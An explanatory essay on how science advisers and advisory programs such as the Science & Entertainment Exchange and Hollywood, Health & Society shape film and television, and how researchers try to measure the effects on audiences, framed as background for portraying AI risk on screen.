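# Science Advisers in Film and Television: Their Track Record and What It Means for Portraying AI Risk

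## What science advice in film and television is, and how its effects are measured

Science advice in film and television is the help that scientists, doctors and other experts give to the makers of screen fiction. These experts are called science consultants or advisers. Some answer a single question from a writer over the telephone, while others read scripts, coach actors or spend weeks on the set. The practice goes back to silent film. For *Frau im Mond* (1929), about a flight to the Moon, the German director Fritz Lang hired the rocket scientist Hermann Oberth and helped pay for his rocket experiments in return. Science advice became common much later. Kirby (2003), in *Scientists on the set*, counted 101 films that had used a consultant. The years 1990 to 2001 accounted for 36% of them, and no other decade for more than 11%. Well-known later productions with scientific consultants include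 the epidemic film *Contagion* and the series *Breaking Bad*, according to *Scientists and scientific organizations can become involved in media production*, a 2016 overview.

Much of the advice now reaches writers through advisory programs, which are standing organisations that match writers and producers with experts, usually for free. The US National Academy of Sciences runs the Science and Entertainment Exchange, and the University of Southern California runs Hollywood, Health & Society, which began with health. The programs' funders hope that audiences will come away better informed. How often that happens matters to anyone who wants films to portray the risks of advanced AI accurately, because most experience with science advice comes from other subjects, especially medicine.

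### What each side wants

Film-makers want audiences to find their films believable, and a science consultant helps them avoid mistakes that would get in the way. Consultants are also useful for publicity, and Kirby describes studios that put their scientists in press material and in front of reporters. Accuracy is seldom the goal in itself. According to Progress Educational Trust's review of his later book, *Lab Coats in Hollywood*, Kirby thinks film-makers use science only if it helps them reach their own ends.

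Pressure from advocacy groups has also led some television writers to seek expert advice. In *Entertainment-Education, American Style* (2021), Kate Langrall Folb, who directs Hollywood, Health & Society, and Erica Rosenthal, who led its research for eight years, describe how scores of these groups lobbied Hollywood in the late 1990s. Some writers found the pressure overwhelming and turned to government health agencies for what Folb and Rosenthal call "accuracy without an agenda". Writers still have to put audience size ahead of any public health message, although angry letters and social media posts about errors give them some commercial reason to get things right.

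Experts have mixed motives for advising. The virologist Anne Simon took no fee for her work on *The X-Files* and regarded it as a service to science. The anatomist Stuart Sumida charged between $100 and $200 an hour. Kirby found that consultants more often accepted research money or no payment than a salary. The large audience also attracts them. Physics World's *Lights, camera, science* points out that a consultant on a science-fiction film can address millions of people, far more than will read the consultant's papers.

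Institutions also want to protect their reputations, which can lead them to put accuracy second. According to a scientist Kirby interviewed, NASA declined to take part in *Red Planet* (2000) because one astronaut shoots another in the script. But it approved *Mission to Mars* (2000), a film built around the "face on Mars", even though NASA has repeatedly denied that the feature is a face.

### Accuracy, plausibility and entertainment education

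A story is accurate when what it implies about the world matches the best available evidence. During preparations for *Outbreak* (1995), an executive producer wanted to show an evil, writhing virus. The consultant, Donna Cline, explained that viruses cannot move by themselves, and the producer dropped the idea. Accuracy also covers how often things happen. A hospital drama whose doctors perform every procedure correctly is still inaccurate if its patients recover far more often than real ones.

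A story is plausible if the audience finds it believable, and it can be plausible without being accurate. Ron Rogge, a laboratory technician, equipped the genetics laboratory in *Jurassic Park* (1993) with the most expensive and best-looking equipment available, and the set decorators put a dinosaur hatchery in the middle of the room. Few real institutions could have afforded such a laboratory, but many geneticists praised it as authentic.

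Kirby concludes from cases like this that viewers cannot tell a consultant's correction from a designer's invention, because both look equally realistic on screen. He adds that a studio that advertises its scientists makes the inventions more credible along with the facts. He therefore thinks scientists worry too much about accuracy and do more good by removing the mad-scientist stereotype and conveying the excitement of research. That may be right for a space agency that wants enthusiasm for Mars. It is much less help to a health agency that wants people to know which symptoms need a doctor, because enthusiasm doesn't teach them the symptoms.

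*The Status of Entertainment-Education* (Singhal and Rogers, 2004) defines entertainment education as designing a media message both to entertain and to educate, in order to increase knowledge, create favourable attitudes, shift social norms and change behaviour. In August 2001 a character in the American soap opera *The Bold and the Beautiful* learned that he had HIV. Calls to the government's AIDS hotline in that hour rose to about 16 times the number in the hour before, according to *Popular Media and Social Change* (Singhal, 2007). Science advice overlaps with entertainment education, but an astronomer who corrects the density of a comet is not trying to change anyone's behaviour. Folb and Rosenthal say their program differs from traditional entertainment education because it works with existing shows and leaves the point of view to the writers.

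### From the advice to the viewer

Science advice can leave the public better informed only if a production asks for it and uses it, people watch the result, and their beliefs become more accurate. To make a difference to their lives, that change must also last or lead to some action.

If any of these steps fails, the others have no effect. The social psychologist William McGuire made the same point about persuasion in general. He divided the audience's part into twelve steps, from exposure and attention, through understanding and agreement, to memory, action and habit. According to the Communication Initiative's summary of the theory, *Information-Processing Paradigm*, a person reaches each step only by succeeding at all the earlier ones. If 90% of the people who reached each step got through it, only 28% of the audience would complete all twelve.

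A simple product gives the size of the effect for an average piece of advice:

people better informed = share of advice used × number of viewers × change in the share of viewers who are right

Suppose, purely for illustration, that productions use 30% of the advice they receive, 10 million people watch, and the share of viewers who hold the correct belief rises by 5 percentage points, say from 40% to 45%. Each suggestion would then inform an average of 0.30 × 10,000,000 × 0.05 = 150,000 people. Out of ten suggestions, productions would drop seven, and the other three would inform 500,000 people each. If half of those people had forgotten the point six months later, the lasting gain would average 75,000 people per suggestion.

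The formula is inaccurate if its quantities are correlated. If one show has 18 million viewers and uses 10% of the advice it gets, and another has 2 million viewers and uses 50%, the averages are still 30% and 10 million. But the gain per suggestion is now 90,000 people for the large show and 50,000 for the small one, an average of 70,000. When popular shows use less of the advice they get, the benefit can fall by more than half even though both averages stay the same. The last term can also be negative if a consultant's name on the poster helps a false idea spread.

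Records from advisory programs give some information about the early steps. *Life and Death in The Pitt* (Rosenthal, Watson-Currie and colleagues, 2025) cites a ten-year analysis of Hollywood, Health & Society in which each $100,000 of funding corresponded to an average of 19 consultations and 13 aired storylines. An aired storyline may omit the expert's main point, so 13 out of 19 is not the share of advice used. Ratings give the number of viewers, but changes in what those viewers believe are much harder to establish.

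### Four ways to study the effects

Nobody can observe the same person both having seen an episode and not having seen it, so researchers use a comparison group to estimate what would have happened without the episode. The World Bank's *Impact evaluation in practice*, a handbook for people who evaluate public programs, sets three conditions for this group. Its members must resemble the people who received the program on average, be likely to respond to the program in the same way, and not have been exposed to different outside influences in the meantime. Studies of film and television vary widely in how well they meet these conditions.

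In a content analysis, researchers count what appears in a sample of episodes according to fixed rules. Folb and Rosenthal describe a study of 129 immigrant characters in 97 episodes from the 2018–2019 television season. Of these characters, 22% had some association with a crime, far more than in real life. Such counts are the natural way to find out whether fiction misrepresents how often things happen, and comparing scripts before and after a consultation could show what the advice changed. But content analysis cannot show whether viewers believed what they saw. For that reason, Everytown for Gun Safety Support Fund's *Gun Safety Depictions on TV* paired a content analysis of two seasons of television drama with an experiment on audiences.

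Another approach is to compare viewers with non-viewers. In the summer of 2025, Rosenthal and colleagues surveyed 709 people who had watched *The Pitt*, a hospital drama set in Pittsburgh, and 700 who had not. People who had seen its storylines about organ donation or the end of life were two to three times as likely as the others to have looked for information on the subject or shared it. The main advantage of such surveys is that the viewers watched at home by choice.

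Choice is also their weakness. Selection bias is the error that arises when people who choose to watch something already differ from those who do not, in ways that affect the result. In the simplest case:

observed difference = effect of the story + difference that would have existed anyway

If viewers are 12 points ahead of non-viewers but would have been 7 points ahead without the show, the show accounts for only 5 points. The survey measures the 12-point gap but not how much of it would have existed anyway.

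The *Pitt* survey shows how large such differences can be. Of the people who saw the end of the organ donation storyline, 52% had a bachelor's degree, compared with 37% of those who saw none of it. More of them had household incomes of $100,000 or above (35% against 23%), and more called themselves liberal (48% against 34%). They were also more likely to have already taken at least one relevant step, such as registering as a donor or making a living will (57% against 41%). Because the survey took place after the season had ended, the show may have prompted some of those steps, but it can't explain the differences in education and income. The researchers also excluded people who had given up after one or two episodes, which left only viewers who had chosen to keep watching.

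Rosenthal and colleagues controlled statistically for eleven differences between the groups. Other researchers at the same centre have used matching, which pairs each viewer with a non-viewer who was about equally likely to seek the program out. Folb and Rosenthal give the example of *Waiting for "Superman"*, a documentary whose audience may have started out with quite different attitudes from everyone else's. Both methods adjust only for traits that the survey measured. Someone who has recently lost a parent might be drawn both to a hospital drama and to making a living will, and no question in the *Pitt* survey would have detected that.

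Choosing a better comparison group can do more than statistical adjustment to make viewers and non-viewers comparable. To study an 11-minute storyline about a transgender teenager in the series *Royal Pains*, Folb, Rosenthal and their colleagues surveyed only regular viewers of the series and compared those who had seen the episode with those who had missed it. The network had not advertised the storyline, so people had little reason to seek out or avoid the episode because of its subject.

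In a before-and-after survey, the same people answer the same questions twice, so fixed differences between them cannot explain a change in their answers. In 2018 the political drama *Madam Secretary* broadcast an episode about a false warning of nuclear attack. Among viewers who identified as Democrats, the share who knew the meaning of "hair-trigger alert", the practice of keeping missiles ready for immediate launch, rose from 55.3% to 75.3%, according to Hollywood, Health & Society's *Projects and Publications* (2019).

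Twenty points is a large gain, but comparing surveys from before and after the episode can't separate its effect from that of anything else that happened in between. The World Bank handbook gives the example of farmers whose rice yields rise by 100 kilograms a hectare after they receive small loans. The loans added less than that if rainfall also improved, and more if there was a drought. Hollywood, Health & Society ran a social media campaign alongside the *Madam Secretary* broadcast, including an online question session that drew 6,000 people, and viewers could have learned the term there. Answering the first survey may also have led some people to look it up.

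A randomised experiment assigns people by chance to see different things. With enough participants, the groups will be alike on average, even in traits nobody measured, so researchers can attribute later differences to what people saw. Hollywood, Health & Society used this design to test a segment about food on the satirical *Daily Show*. A month later, people who had seen the segment knew more than people who had seen or read ordinary news on the same subject, and reported eating more fruit and vegetables.

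Experiments also have drawbacks. Participants watch because a researcher asked them to, often see only a short extract, and may pay closer attention than they would at home. Experiments also don't show who would have chosen to watch. Folb and Rosenthal explain that their centre usually prefers surveys of regular viewers to tightly controlled experiments because producers want to know how their actual audience responds in ordinary conditions. The centre rarely follows people for long, since tracking them is expensive and many drop out. Of the 25 impact studies whose methods Hollywood, Health & Society described in its 2019 list, only three included an experiment.

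### The effect of the story and the effect of the advice

Even a perfect experiment can measure the effect of a story without measuring the effect of the science advice that went into it. The story's effect is the difference in belief between people who saw it and comparable people who did not. To measure the effect of the advice, researchers would have to compare people who saw the advised version with people who saw, or would have seen, a version made without advice.

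An episode can have a much larger effect than the scientific advice behind it. Suppose that 50% of people who have not seen an episode are right about some medical fact, and that 58% are right after seeing it. Without an adviser, the writers would have made a slightly vaguer episode, after which 55% would have been right. The episode therefore adds 8 percentage points, but only 3 of them are due to the advice. In an audience of 10 million, that means 800,000 more people are right after seeing the episode, and the adviser is responsible for 300,000 of them.

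Comparing viewers with non-viewers can also understate the effect of advice. Suppose that without the adviser, the writers would have repeated a myth and lowered the share to 45%, but the adviser's correction kept it at 50%. The comparison would find no effect, although the advice had prevented a drop of 5 percentage points.

Stories can teach without being accurate. In a study of organ donation storylines in several American dramas, Hollywood, Health & Society reports, viewers gained knowledge from each drama even though some of the content was wrong. Evidence that viewers learned from an advised series therefore does not establish that they learned because of the advisers. *The Pitt* had expert help on all 15 episodes of its first season, so there is no version without that help to compare it with. Rosenthal and colleagues still recommend, based on their survey, that producers use expert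 consultants. This advice may be sound, but the survey could not have tested it. The centre that carried out the survey also runs the program that advised the series, which is another reason to want a stronger study design.

Researchers could measure the effect of an adviser's correction by showing some viewers a scene with the correction and others the same scene without it. A study based on the drama *American Crime* used a similar design. Its researchers varied a storyline about abortion so that either the character or her circumstances were responsible for her situation. Viewers who saw the version in which the character was responsible tended to blame women who have abortions more for their situation. In practice, this design is hard to apply to science advice because a production normally films only one version of a scene, and the draft that the adviser corrected never reaches an audience.

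Sometimes it is unclear what would have been made without the advice. Hollywood, Health & Society brought nuclear experts into the *Madam Secretary* writers' room partly to inspire stories about nuclear weapons. If the writers would otherwise have made a less accurate episode about a false alarm, the finished episode should be compared with that one. If they would have written about something else, the advisers deserve credit for everything viewers learned about nuclear weapons, minus whatever viewers would have learned from the episode it replaced.

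## How advisory programs connect writers with experts

Most requests for advice begin with a writer who has a question and a deadline. In 2015 the writers of *Royal Pains* wanted help with a storyline about Anna, a transgender teenager whose transition is causing health problems. They contacted Hollywood, Health & Society, which put them in touch with John Turco, an expert in transgender hormone therapy. In the episode, as Folb and Rosenthal describe it, Anna has a clotting disorder that estrogen makes worse, and her doctor hesitates to let her keep taking it. He eventually realizes he must weigh the danger of clots against the harm that stopping estrogen would do to her mental health. The writers wanted more than a medical story, so they also had the doctor show compassion for Anna.

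### From the first call to the script

Program staff take a writer's request and choose the expert. At the Science and Entertainment Exchange, a writer can phone a hotline (1-844-NEED-SCI), send an email or fill in a form at any stage of a project. According to the Exchange's *Request a Technical Consult*, staff may suggest several experts if a question crosses disciplines, since a doctorate in physics doesn't qualify someone to answer questions about biology. Physics Today's *Scientists entertain Hollywood queries* describes some of the first requests, including one for a graduate student to read a draft script, one for an epidemiologist to help with a new series, and one for a group of scientists to suggest plot ideas for a blockbuster.

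Staff also consider an expert's attitude to fiction. In Sloan Science & Film's interview *The Science & Entertainment Exchange*, the program's managers said they choose consultants who understand that a plausible scene sometimes serves a story better than a strictly accurate one. An expert who insists on strict accuracy is less likely to be chosen, so staff make some of the trade-off between accuracy and plausibility before any scientist has seen the script.

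The conversation is usually short. Hollywood, Health & Society schedules calls of 30 to 60 minutes during office hours and handles some questions by email. Its experts get no pay or screen credit, and they aren't allowed to pitch story ideas on the call. The Exchange tells writers to expect a couple of hours of an expert's time for free and to consider paying for anything more. It doesn't negotiate fees or take a commission.

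Even a short conversation can add something to a plot. According to the science writer Alaina Levine, when the makers of the Marvel film *Thor: The Dark World* called the hotline, the Exchange put them in touch with Sean Carroll, an astrophysicist at Caltech. He suggested linking the film's fantasy world to the real one with an Einstein-Rosen bridge, a hypothetical tunnel through space-time. Carroll was offering a scientific idea that suited a story about gods and magic, rather than correcting a mistake.

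Some experts never hear from the production again, while others keep working with it. First Encounter Productions' *The Science & Entertainment Exchange* describes how the program introduced an independent film company to the Harvard geneticist Ting Wu, who became the science adviser on its first fiction feature. Hollywood, Health & Society helps promote finished episodes on social media. Until then, its experts must keep the consultation confidential, and the Exchange's staff and experts often sign nondisclosure agreements. Confidentiality protects the plot but also keeps outside researchers from comparing drafts written before and after the advice.

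The people making a film or show decide which advice to use. The Science & Entertainment Exchange tells scientists that they will "probably not" have the final word on the science, and that the writer they speak to may not have it either. *Teaching medicine with the help of "Dr. House"* (Jerrentrup, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) reports that Martin Kaplan, founding director of the center that houses Hollywood, Health & Society, has described Hollywood, Health & Society as a "use us as you choose" service.

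### The Science and Entertainment Exchange

The National Academy of Sciences, a private non-profit institution that Congress chartered in 1863 to give the nation scientific advice, launched the Science & Entertainment Exchange in late 2008. By its own count, the Exchange has since arranged more than 4,000 consultations and held more than 350 events and tours, mostly in Los Angeles. It has also taken small groups of film-makers and scientists on more than a dozen weekend retreats. The events are meant to give writers ideas before they have a question to ask. Ann Merchant, who oversees the program at the Academy, told engineering educators that it was as much about cultural exchange as about science advice. Her slides, *The National Academy of Sciences Wants to Go to Hollywood!* (Merchant, 2018), include the "note to self" "We are not the accuracy police!"

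That motto is sensible for a program that has no power over a script, and it fits the Exchange's stated aims of improving the portrayal of science and scientists and making science more accessible and inspiring. Merchant has spoken of challenging stereotypes with more diverse scientist characters and of influencing the next generation of scientists and engineers. By this standard, advice can succeed by giving audiences a warmer view of scientists, even if they learn no facts.

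The Science & Entertainment Exchange has described its purpose as delivering "sometimes subtle, but nevertheless powerful, messages about science". Elsewhere, it describes "Job #1" more modestly as making it easier for film-makers to use science in their work.

The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a private funder of science and technology projects, has supported the Exchange from the start. It gave the Exchange $200,000 (Sloan Foundation, 2012), then $600,000 in 2014, $500,000 in 2017 and $499,995 in 2020. The 2023 grant was for $299,285, which is 40% less than the 2020 grant for the same three-year term. It runs out in 2026, and Sloan does not appear to have announced another.

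The Exchange still offers consultations, but its parent institution is losing federal funding. Zhang (2026), in *Report Shows National Academies Spending Drop as Trump Threatens Funding*, reports that the Academy's operating arm lost more than 50 federal contracts and cut its staff from 1,200 to 1,000. In recent months, President Trump and other Republicans have proposed ending federal funding for the National Academies. Private money may not fully protect the Exchange, since staff shortages have also affected work that philanthropists largely pay for. But the Academy ran a $3.6 million surplus in 2025, and Zhang reports no cuts to the Exchange itself.

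### Hollywood, Health & Society

Hollywood, Health & Society grew out of a small unit at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. The CDC set up the unit in 1998, as part of its work on HIV prevention, to answer questions from Hollywood. So many writers got in touch that in 2000 the agency sought an outside organisation to take over. It chose the Norman Lear Center, a new institute at the University of Southern California that the television producer Norman Lear had founded with a large gift. The CDC's five-year award covered expert help for writers and research on how entertainment affects audiences.

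Grants still pay for the whole program and have influenced which subjects it covers. Folb and Rosenthal write that the program took up climate change around 2011, when it was a growing concern at the CDC and among other funders. A grant from the California Endowment later paid for work on the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law, and in 2015 the funder N Square paid for work on nuclear weapons. The program's past and present funders also include the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. Writers can still ask about anything, but funders influence which subjects the program brings to their attention.

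The program offers writers illustrated tip sheets that explain a subject. Staff also bring experts into writers' rooms for briefings, hold panel discussions and take writers on field trips, for instance to NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Fifty-five writers, producers and other industry professionals came to one event, which the program organized with a medical research body, the Southern California Clinical and Translational Science Institute (SC CTSI). SC CTSI credits these efforts with a later storyline in the hospital drama *Grey's Anatomy* about clinical trials and a rare breast cancer. However, an executive producer of the series spoke at the event, so its makers may already have been interested in the subject.

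The Lear Center set up its own research arm, the Media Impact Project, in 2013. The project evaluates storylines for the center and for paying clients, including advocacy groups. Unlike most outsiders, its researchers can reach writers and sometimes see scripts before broadcast. They are not neutral, however. A 2026 report from the Norman Lear Center describes the project's goal as "to prove that media matters" and to improve media for the public good. Folb and Rosenthal add that they hesitate to take on research meant to be used as a "stick" against the industry, because the program depends on good relations with it. This is understandable, but it gives the researchers with the best access a reason to avoid studies that might embarrass a production.

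The program was still expanding in August 2025, when Hollywood, Health & Society (2025) announced a partnership with the Entertainment Industries Council, a non-profit founded in 1983 that advises writers on addiction, mental health and suicide prevention. The announcement listed four supporters, including the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a large health charity. It did not list the CDC, which Hollywood, Health & Society (2023) had included among "past and present" funders. Neither list was complete, so this doesn't show that CDC funding has ended. In 2026 the program held a sold-out panel about its own work at the ATX TV Festival in Texas.

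### The designated-driver campaign

The best-known American effort to place a health message in television fiction, the designated-driver campaign, worked differently. Jay Winsten of the Harvard School of Public Health wanted to spread the Scandinavian custom of having one member of a group stay sober and drive the others home. He got the idea for the campaign after a drunk driver killed Dennis Kauff, a Boston television reporter, in 1985. Winsten first worked with Kauff's station in Massachusetts, then took the campaign to Hollywood in late 1988.

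Winsten made one specific request, that characters use or mention designated drivers. The Harvard Crimson's *SPH Joins TV Alcohol Program* reported that he had enlisted 13 television studios. By the end of the campaign, writers had worked the idea into more than 160 episodes of popular series such as *Cheers* and *L.A. Law*, according to Harvard Gazette's *Life of the party* (2010). His Harvard colleague Barry Bloom explains that Winsten encouraged writers to show the custom as normal behaviour instead of lecturing viewers about it. The campaign also secured more than $100 million a year in donated airtime.

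In polls from 1991, 97% of Americans aged 18 to 24 knew of the designated-driver program and viewed it favourably, according to a Johns Hopkins Medicine blog. The program also aimed to reduce deaths, but the evidence on that is harder to interpret. According to Winsten's figures, quoted in Now I Know's *How Hollywood and Harvard Partnered to Save Lives*, there were 23,626 alcohol-related road deaths a year when the campaign began and 25% fewer four years later, a drop of about 5,900 a year.

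Winsten points out that deaths had not fallen since 1985, which makes it less likely that the drop continued an earlier trend. But he also credits new laws and police enforcement, and national totals can't show how much each contributed. The effect of the television episodes is hard to separate from that of the rest of the campaign, because viewers also saw public service announcements with the same message. Comparing regions would have been difficult because the networks broadcast the episodes nationwide. Deaths kept falling long after the campaign, to about 13,000 a year by its 21st anniversary, according to Harvard Magazine's *A Milestone for the Designated Driver*. A lasting habit, tougher laws or safer cars could explain that later decline.

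Merchant cited the Harvard campaign in her slides about the Exchange as an example of what television can do, but it is weak evidence for the Exchange's own approach, even if it prevented all 5,900 of those deaths a year. Winsten's writers repeated one simple instruction in scores of episodes, and a character could act on it in a single line of dialogue. The Exchange's experts answer thousands of unrelated questions, including some about wormholes for a superhero film, and do not ask for any particular message.

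### Grants for scripts

The Sloan Foundation also pays film-makers directly, so it can influence a project before its script is finished. In 2024 it awarded the American Film Institute's film school $340,000 over three years. According to Sloan's *American Film Institute* (2024), the money supports awards for scripts that depict science accurately, short films on scientific themes and help for graduates who want to sell such projects. Sloan has also worked with the Toronto International Film Festival on a $35,000 fellowship for writers.

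Scientists have more influence when they help judge grant proposals than when they advise by telephone. At Columbia University, a committee of film teachers, science advisers and Sloan representatives considers proposals for two production grants and three screenplay grants, according to Columbia University School of the Arts' *2023 Sloan Foundation Production & Screenwriting Grant Award Winners* (2023). An applicant who ignores the science may not get a grant. The Exchange complements this program by providing Sloan's film-makers with advisers.

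Grants give scientists more say over the content, but the audience is usually smaller or less certain. Hollywood, Health & Society can advise series that already have millions of viewers. A student script needs a producer, money and a distributor before anyone sees it, and many scripts never get them.

### Advice on climate

When Hollywood, Health & Society turned to climate change, few people in the industry knew much about the subject or how to make a story out of something that seemed so slow. The program held gatherings at Norman Lear's home where senior executives met scientists and campaigners, including the climate scientist James Hansen. It also organised film screenings, panels and trips to see climate research. Most of this was meant to create demand for advice, because writers who weren't planning climate stories wouldn't ask for it.

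Good Energy, an American non-profit that specialises in climate storytelling, published a free guide for screenwriters that drew on a Norman Lear Center study of 37,453 film and television scripts. Only 2.8% of them contained any words related to climate change, according to the Center's *Our Latest News*. Good Energy has also devised a test of whether films acknowledge climate change. In Britain, albert, the screen industry's sustainability organisation, encourages productions to include climate themes in what they make. It also helps them cut their emissions, which they can do without changing the script.

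### What the programs count

The Exchange publishes figures for its own activity, including a total of 4,000 consultations, but there appears to be no outside evaluation of its effect on films or audiences. If each consultation informed an average of 500 people, the total would be 2 million. If each informed 150,000, as in the earlier illustration, the total would be 600 million, with many people counted more than once. The Exchange publishes nothing that makes one of these totals more likely than the other.

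By September 2024, Hollywood, Health & Society had handled 4,800 inquiries and helped with 2,600 storylines that aired. Like the earlier ratio of 13 storylines to 19 consultations, these totals don't show how much of the advice the shows used. The program has also studied what viewers learned from some of the storylines.

Screen credits are a poor guide to how much advice productions use. Hollywood, Health & Society's experts receive none, and the Exchange's experts only sometimes appear under "special thanks". Awards are also poor independent evidence. The Lear Center honoured seven series at its 2025 awards for storytelling on social issues, and at least five of them were on Hollywood, Health & Society's lists of shows it had advised. Both programs also quote satisfied film-makers. Hollywood, Health & Society quotes Jennifer Cecil, an executive producer of the Netflix series *Boots*, as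 saying that the calls "always make the scripts so much better". Such praise is good evidence that writers find the service useful, but not that it makes their scripts more accurate.

The Lear Center monitored prime-time programs for climate storylines from 2012 to 2018, while Hollywood, Health & Society was encouraging writers to cover climate change. Folb and Rosenthal report no measurable increase in the number of these storylines, although they had the impression that some shows were giving the subject more emphasis. The outreach may still have helped, since networks were reluctant to broadcast such stories and there might have been even fewer without it. As of 2021, the center had not studied how any climate storyline that Hollywood, Health & Society had advised on affected viewers.

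## What happens to expert advice during production

Advisory programs count their consultations, but evidence about what productions do with the advice comes mostly from interviews. For *Lab Coats in Hollywood* (2011) and several papers, David Kirby interviewed scientists and film-makers, collected interviews that others had published, and read archived memos and letters. For *Reel Reality* (2003), Frank interviewed producers, publicists and 14 consultants, most of whom had worked on Hollywood films or series. *Science, fiction, and Santa Claus* (2023) reported interviews with 28 writers, directors and producers, and 18 science consultants.

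Most of Frank's consultants said film-makers had almost always followed their advice, often on all but one or two minor points, but according to Kirby, nearly every scientist has a story about advice that film-makers ignored. Both may be right, since someone who made fifty suggestions and had two rejected would have such a story. Nobody counted the suggestions, so the share of advice that productions use, the first term in the earlier formula, is still unknown. These interviews may also make the industry look more receptive than it is, because film-makers who agree to talk about science are probably more interested in it than most.

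### What an adviser can still change

A production starts with an idea, which writers turn into a script. During pre-production, designers plan the sets, props and effects. The cast and crew then shoot the film, and editors assemble it and add sound and visual effects. Changes get more expensive at every stage. Rewriting a page takes a writer an afternoon, while redoing a finished scene can mean rebuilding the set and bringing back the actors.

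An adviser who joins at the idea stage can question the whole premise, but few join that early, and the studio may not welcome the criticism. One of Frank's consultants told a studio that the premise of *Space Cowboys* (2000), in which elderly pilots go into space, was "kind of dumb". The studio made the film with a different consultant.

Advice can change the plot while the script is still being written. An early version of *Twister* (1996) had a single tornado that lasted several days. Frank reports that the consultants said no tornado could last more than a few hours, so the producers switched to an outbreak of many tornadoes. Scientists from the National Severe Storms Laboratory also objected that the script made their laboratory the rich, corporate villain. They showed the producer Kathleen Kennedy equipment held together with wire and duct tape, and she agreed on the spot to change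 the script.

Smaller corrections are also easy at this stage. In the script of *Deep Impact* (1998), the comet was denser than uranium, although comets are mostly ice and dust. The film-makers corrected the density and, after the consultants complained, cut a character, an eccentric astronomer who ran around an observatory naked.

Most of the consultants Frank studied joined during pre-production, when the plot, main characters, budget and schedule already existed. That left mostly dialogue and visuals for them to advise on. One producer asked a consultant for "five or six lines of technobabble" for a landing on Mars. Other consultants made charts, equations and lecture slides to put behind the actors. Frank himself advised a cable television program on archaeology at the very end of pre-production. The producer wanted pith helmets and local people doing the digging, and was disappointed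 to learn that archaeologists almost always dig for themselves. The final sketches mixed a modern dig with one from an adventure film. Frank thought the program's supposed facts were preposterous, but the producer only wanted his help depicting a dig.

Advisers who join late can still influence a film if the director wants their help. The script of *Dante's Peak* (1997), a film about a volcano, was already finished when two volcanologists first saw it. The director told them to rewrite anything that was wrong, and they worked through the night on about 15 pages of comments. In the script, the head of the observatory was an evil bureaucrat who ignored the hero's warnings. The volcanologists turned him into a credible scientist with the doubts that experts have during a real eruption. One of them said that virtually every comment ended up in the film. Frank's consultants overwhelmingly agreed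 that their influence depended on what the director wanted. If the director was indifferent, they could hope for only a small effect on the visuals.

An adviser on set can still stop a mistake before the camera rolls. Ron Howard, the director of *Apollo 13* (1995), told the former NASA employee Gerry Griffin to stay "glued to my hip" and speak up about anything he didn't like. Howard warned that he would overrule Griffin once or twice, and did. Correcting a scene after filming it is much harder. On another film, a consultant noticed that a scene about Saturn's moon Titan used pictures of Venus. The crew replied, "we already shot it". The pictures were too far from the camera for anyone to tell, so the mistake didn't hurt her reputation.

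Advice can also get lost between departments. For *Contact* (1997), in which an astronomer detects a signal from aliens, Tom Kuiper of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory wanted the signal to be a pure tone. He explained this to the film's video supervisor, who couldn't persuade the sound designers, because a pure tone is dull. Kuiper told Kirby that the result sounded like a giant munching corn flakes. Kirby thinks the designers made the right choice for the scene, which is one of the most powerful in the film.

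Television leaves less time for this, so a series tends to keep a consultant on call. Anne Simon, the adviser to *The X-Files*, had regular work on the series, but the plot came first. The show's creator usually knew what he wanted to happen and asked her for an experiment that could lead to it.

### Why film-makers settle for plausibility

According to the summary of Kirby's talk at the University of Notre Dame (2011), consultants' work includes checking facts, helping to design what appears on screen, coaching actors, making stories more plausible and creating dramatic situations. Of these tasks, only fact-checking is mainly about accuracy.

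Film-makers worry most about mistakes that people will notice. One of Frank's consultants worked for a director who wanted his film to pass the "JPL laugh test", meaning that engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory wouldn't snicker at it. Another consultant thought he was there so that sixth graders wouldn't write the director nasty letters. By this standard, an error that nobody notices is harmless. The colourful radar images in *Twister* actually show echoes from trees and buildings, but a consultant said only a radar meteorologist would know. A film can be less accurate and still seem plausible when its audience knows less about the subject.

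Film-makers may also keep an error, even one that viewers might notice, if it makes a better scene. One director asked whether a car could drive across molten lava with a thin crust. The consultant said the car would explode within six seconds. The scene stayed in, and the consultant had to accept that the film needed to "sell some popcorn".

The pressure to tell a good story tends to make dangers bigger. A film-maker quoted in *Science, fiction, and Santa Claus* guessed that the worst nanotechnology could do today was cause a rash, but thought mind control made a better story because "Tom Cruise doesn't need to save you from a rash". More than half of the people interviewed thought accuracy mattered less than the quality of the story. But the paper cites research suggesting that accuracy can make audiences enjoy a film more, so film-makers may exaggerate the conflict between accuracy and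 good storytelling.

Some consultants accept factual errors as long as the film accurately shows how scientists work. One praised *Iron Man* (2008) because its hero runs experiments, asks questions and gets things wrong, even though nobody could build his flying suit.

In an essay on his research, Kirby concludes that the best consultants find ways for accurate science to make a film more entertaining. In *Twister*, for example, the correction gave the film more tornadoes. Kirby (2010) reports in *The Future Is Now*, from Heinlein's archived papers, that the science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein also used this approach on *Destination Moon* (1950). Heinlein had co-written the original script and was the main science consultant. The studio then hired another writer, who added comedy, songs and a dude ranch with singing cowboys, and the film's backers preferred this version.

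Heinlein spent five days writing a furious memo. He listed scientific errors, but mainly argued that the film would succeed commercially if audiences felt they were really going to the Moon, and that the cowboys would spoil that feeling and use up money meant for the special effects. He could also offer publicity from his book publisher, which was willing to promote the film if it was technically accurate. The final script dropped the cowboys and met almost all his objections.

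### Fictional technologies that win support for real ones

Heinlein wanted the film to persuade Americans to support space travel. Kirby calls a fictional technology used to win public support a "diegetic prototype", from "diegesis", film scholars' word for the world inside a story. Unlike an engineer's prototype, which may be expensive and often fails, a fictional one works perfectly, and characters use it in their daily lives. It can therefore persuade an audience that the technology would work, is needed and is safe.

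Kirby's clearest example is the computer that Tom Cruise's character controls with hand gestures in *Minority Report* (2002). Its designer, John Underkoffler, had recently completed a doctorate on interactive technology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He treated the film as a research project and produced a full gesture language, a dictionary and training videos, although only a small part of the language appears on screen. He persuaded the director, Steven Spielberg, to include a flaw. When Cruise's character reaches to shake someone's hand, the computer interprets this as a command and sweeps his data into a corner. The flaw made the machine more believable and countered critics' doubts that such a system could be sensitive enough.

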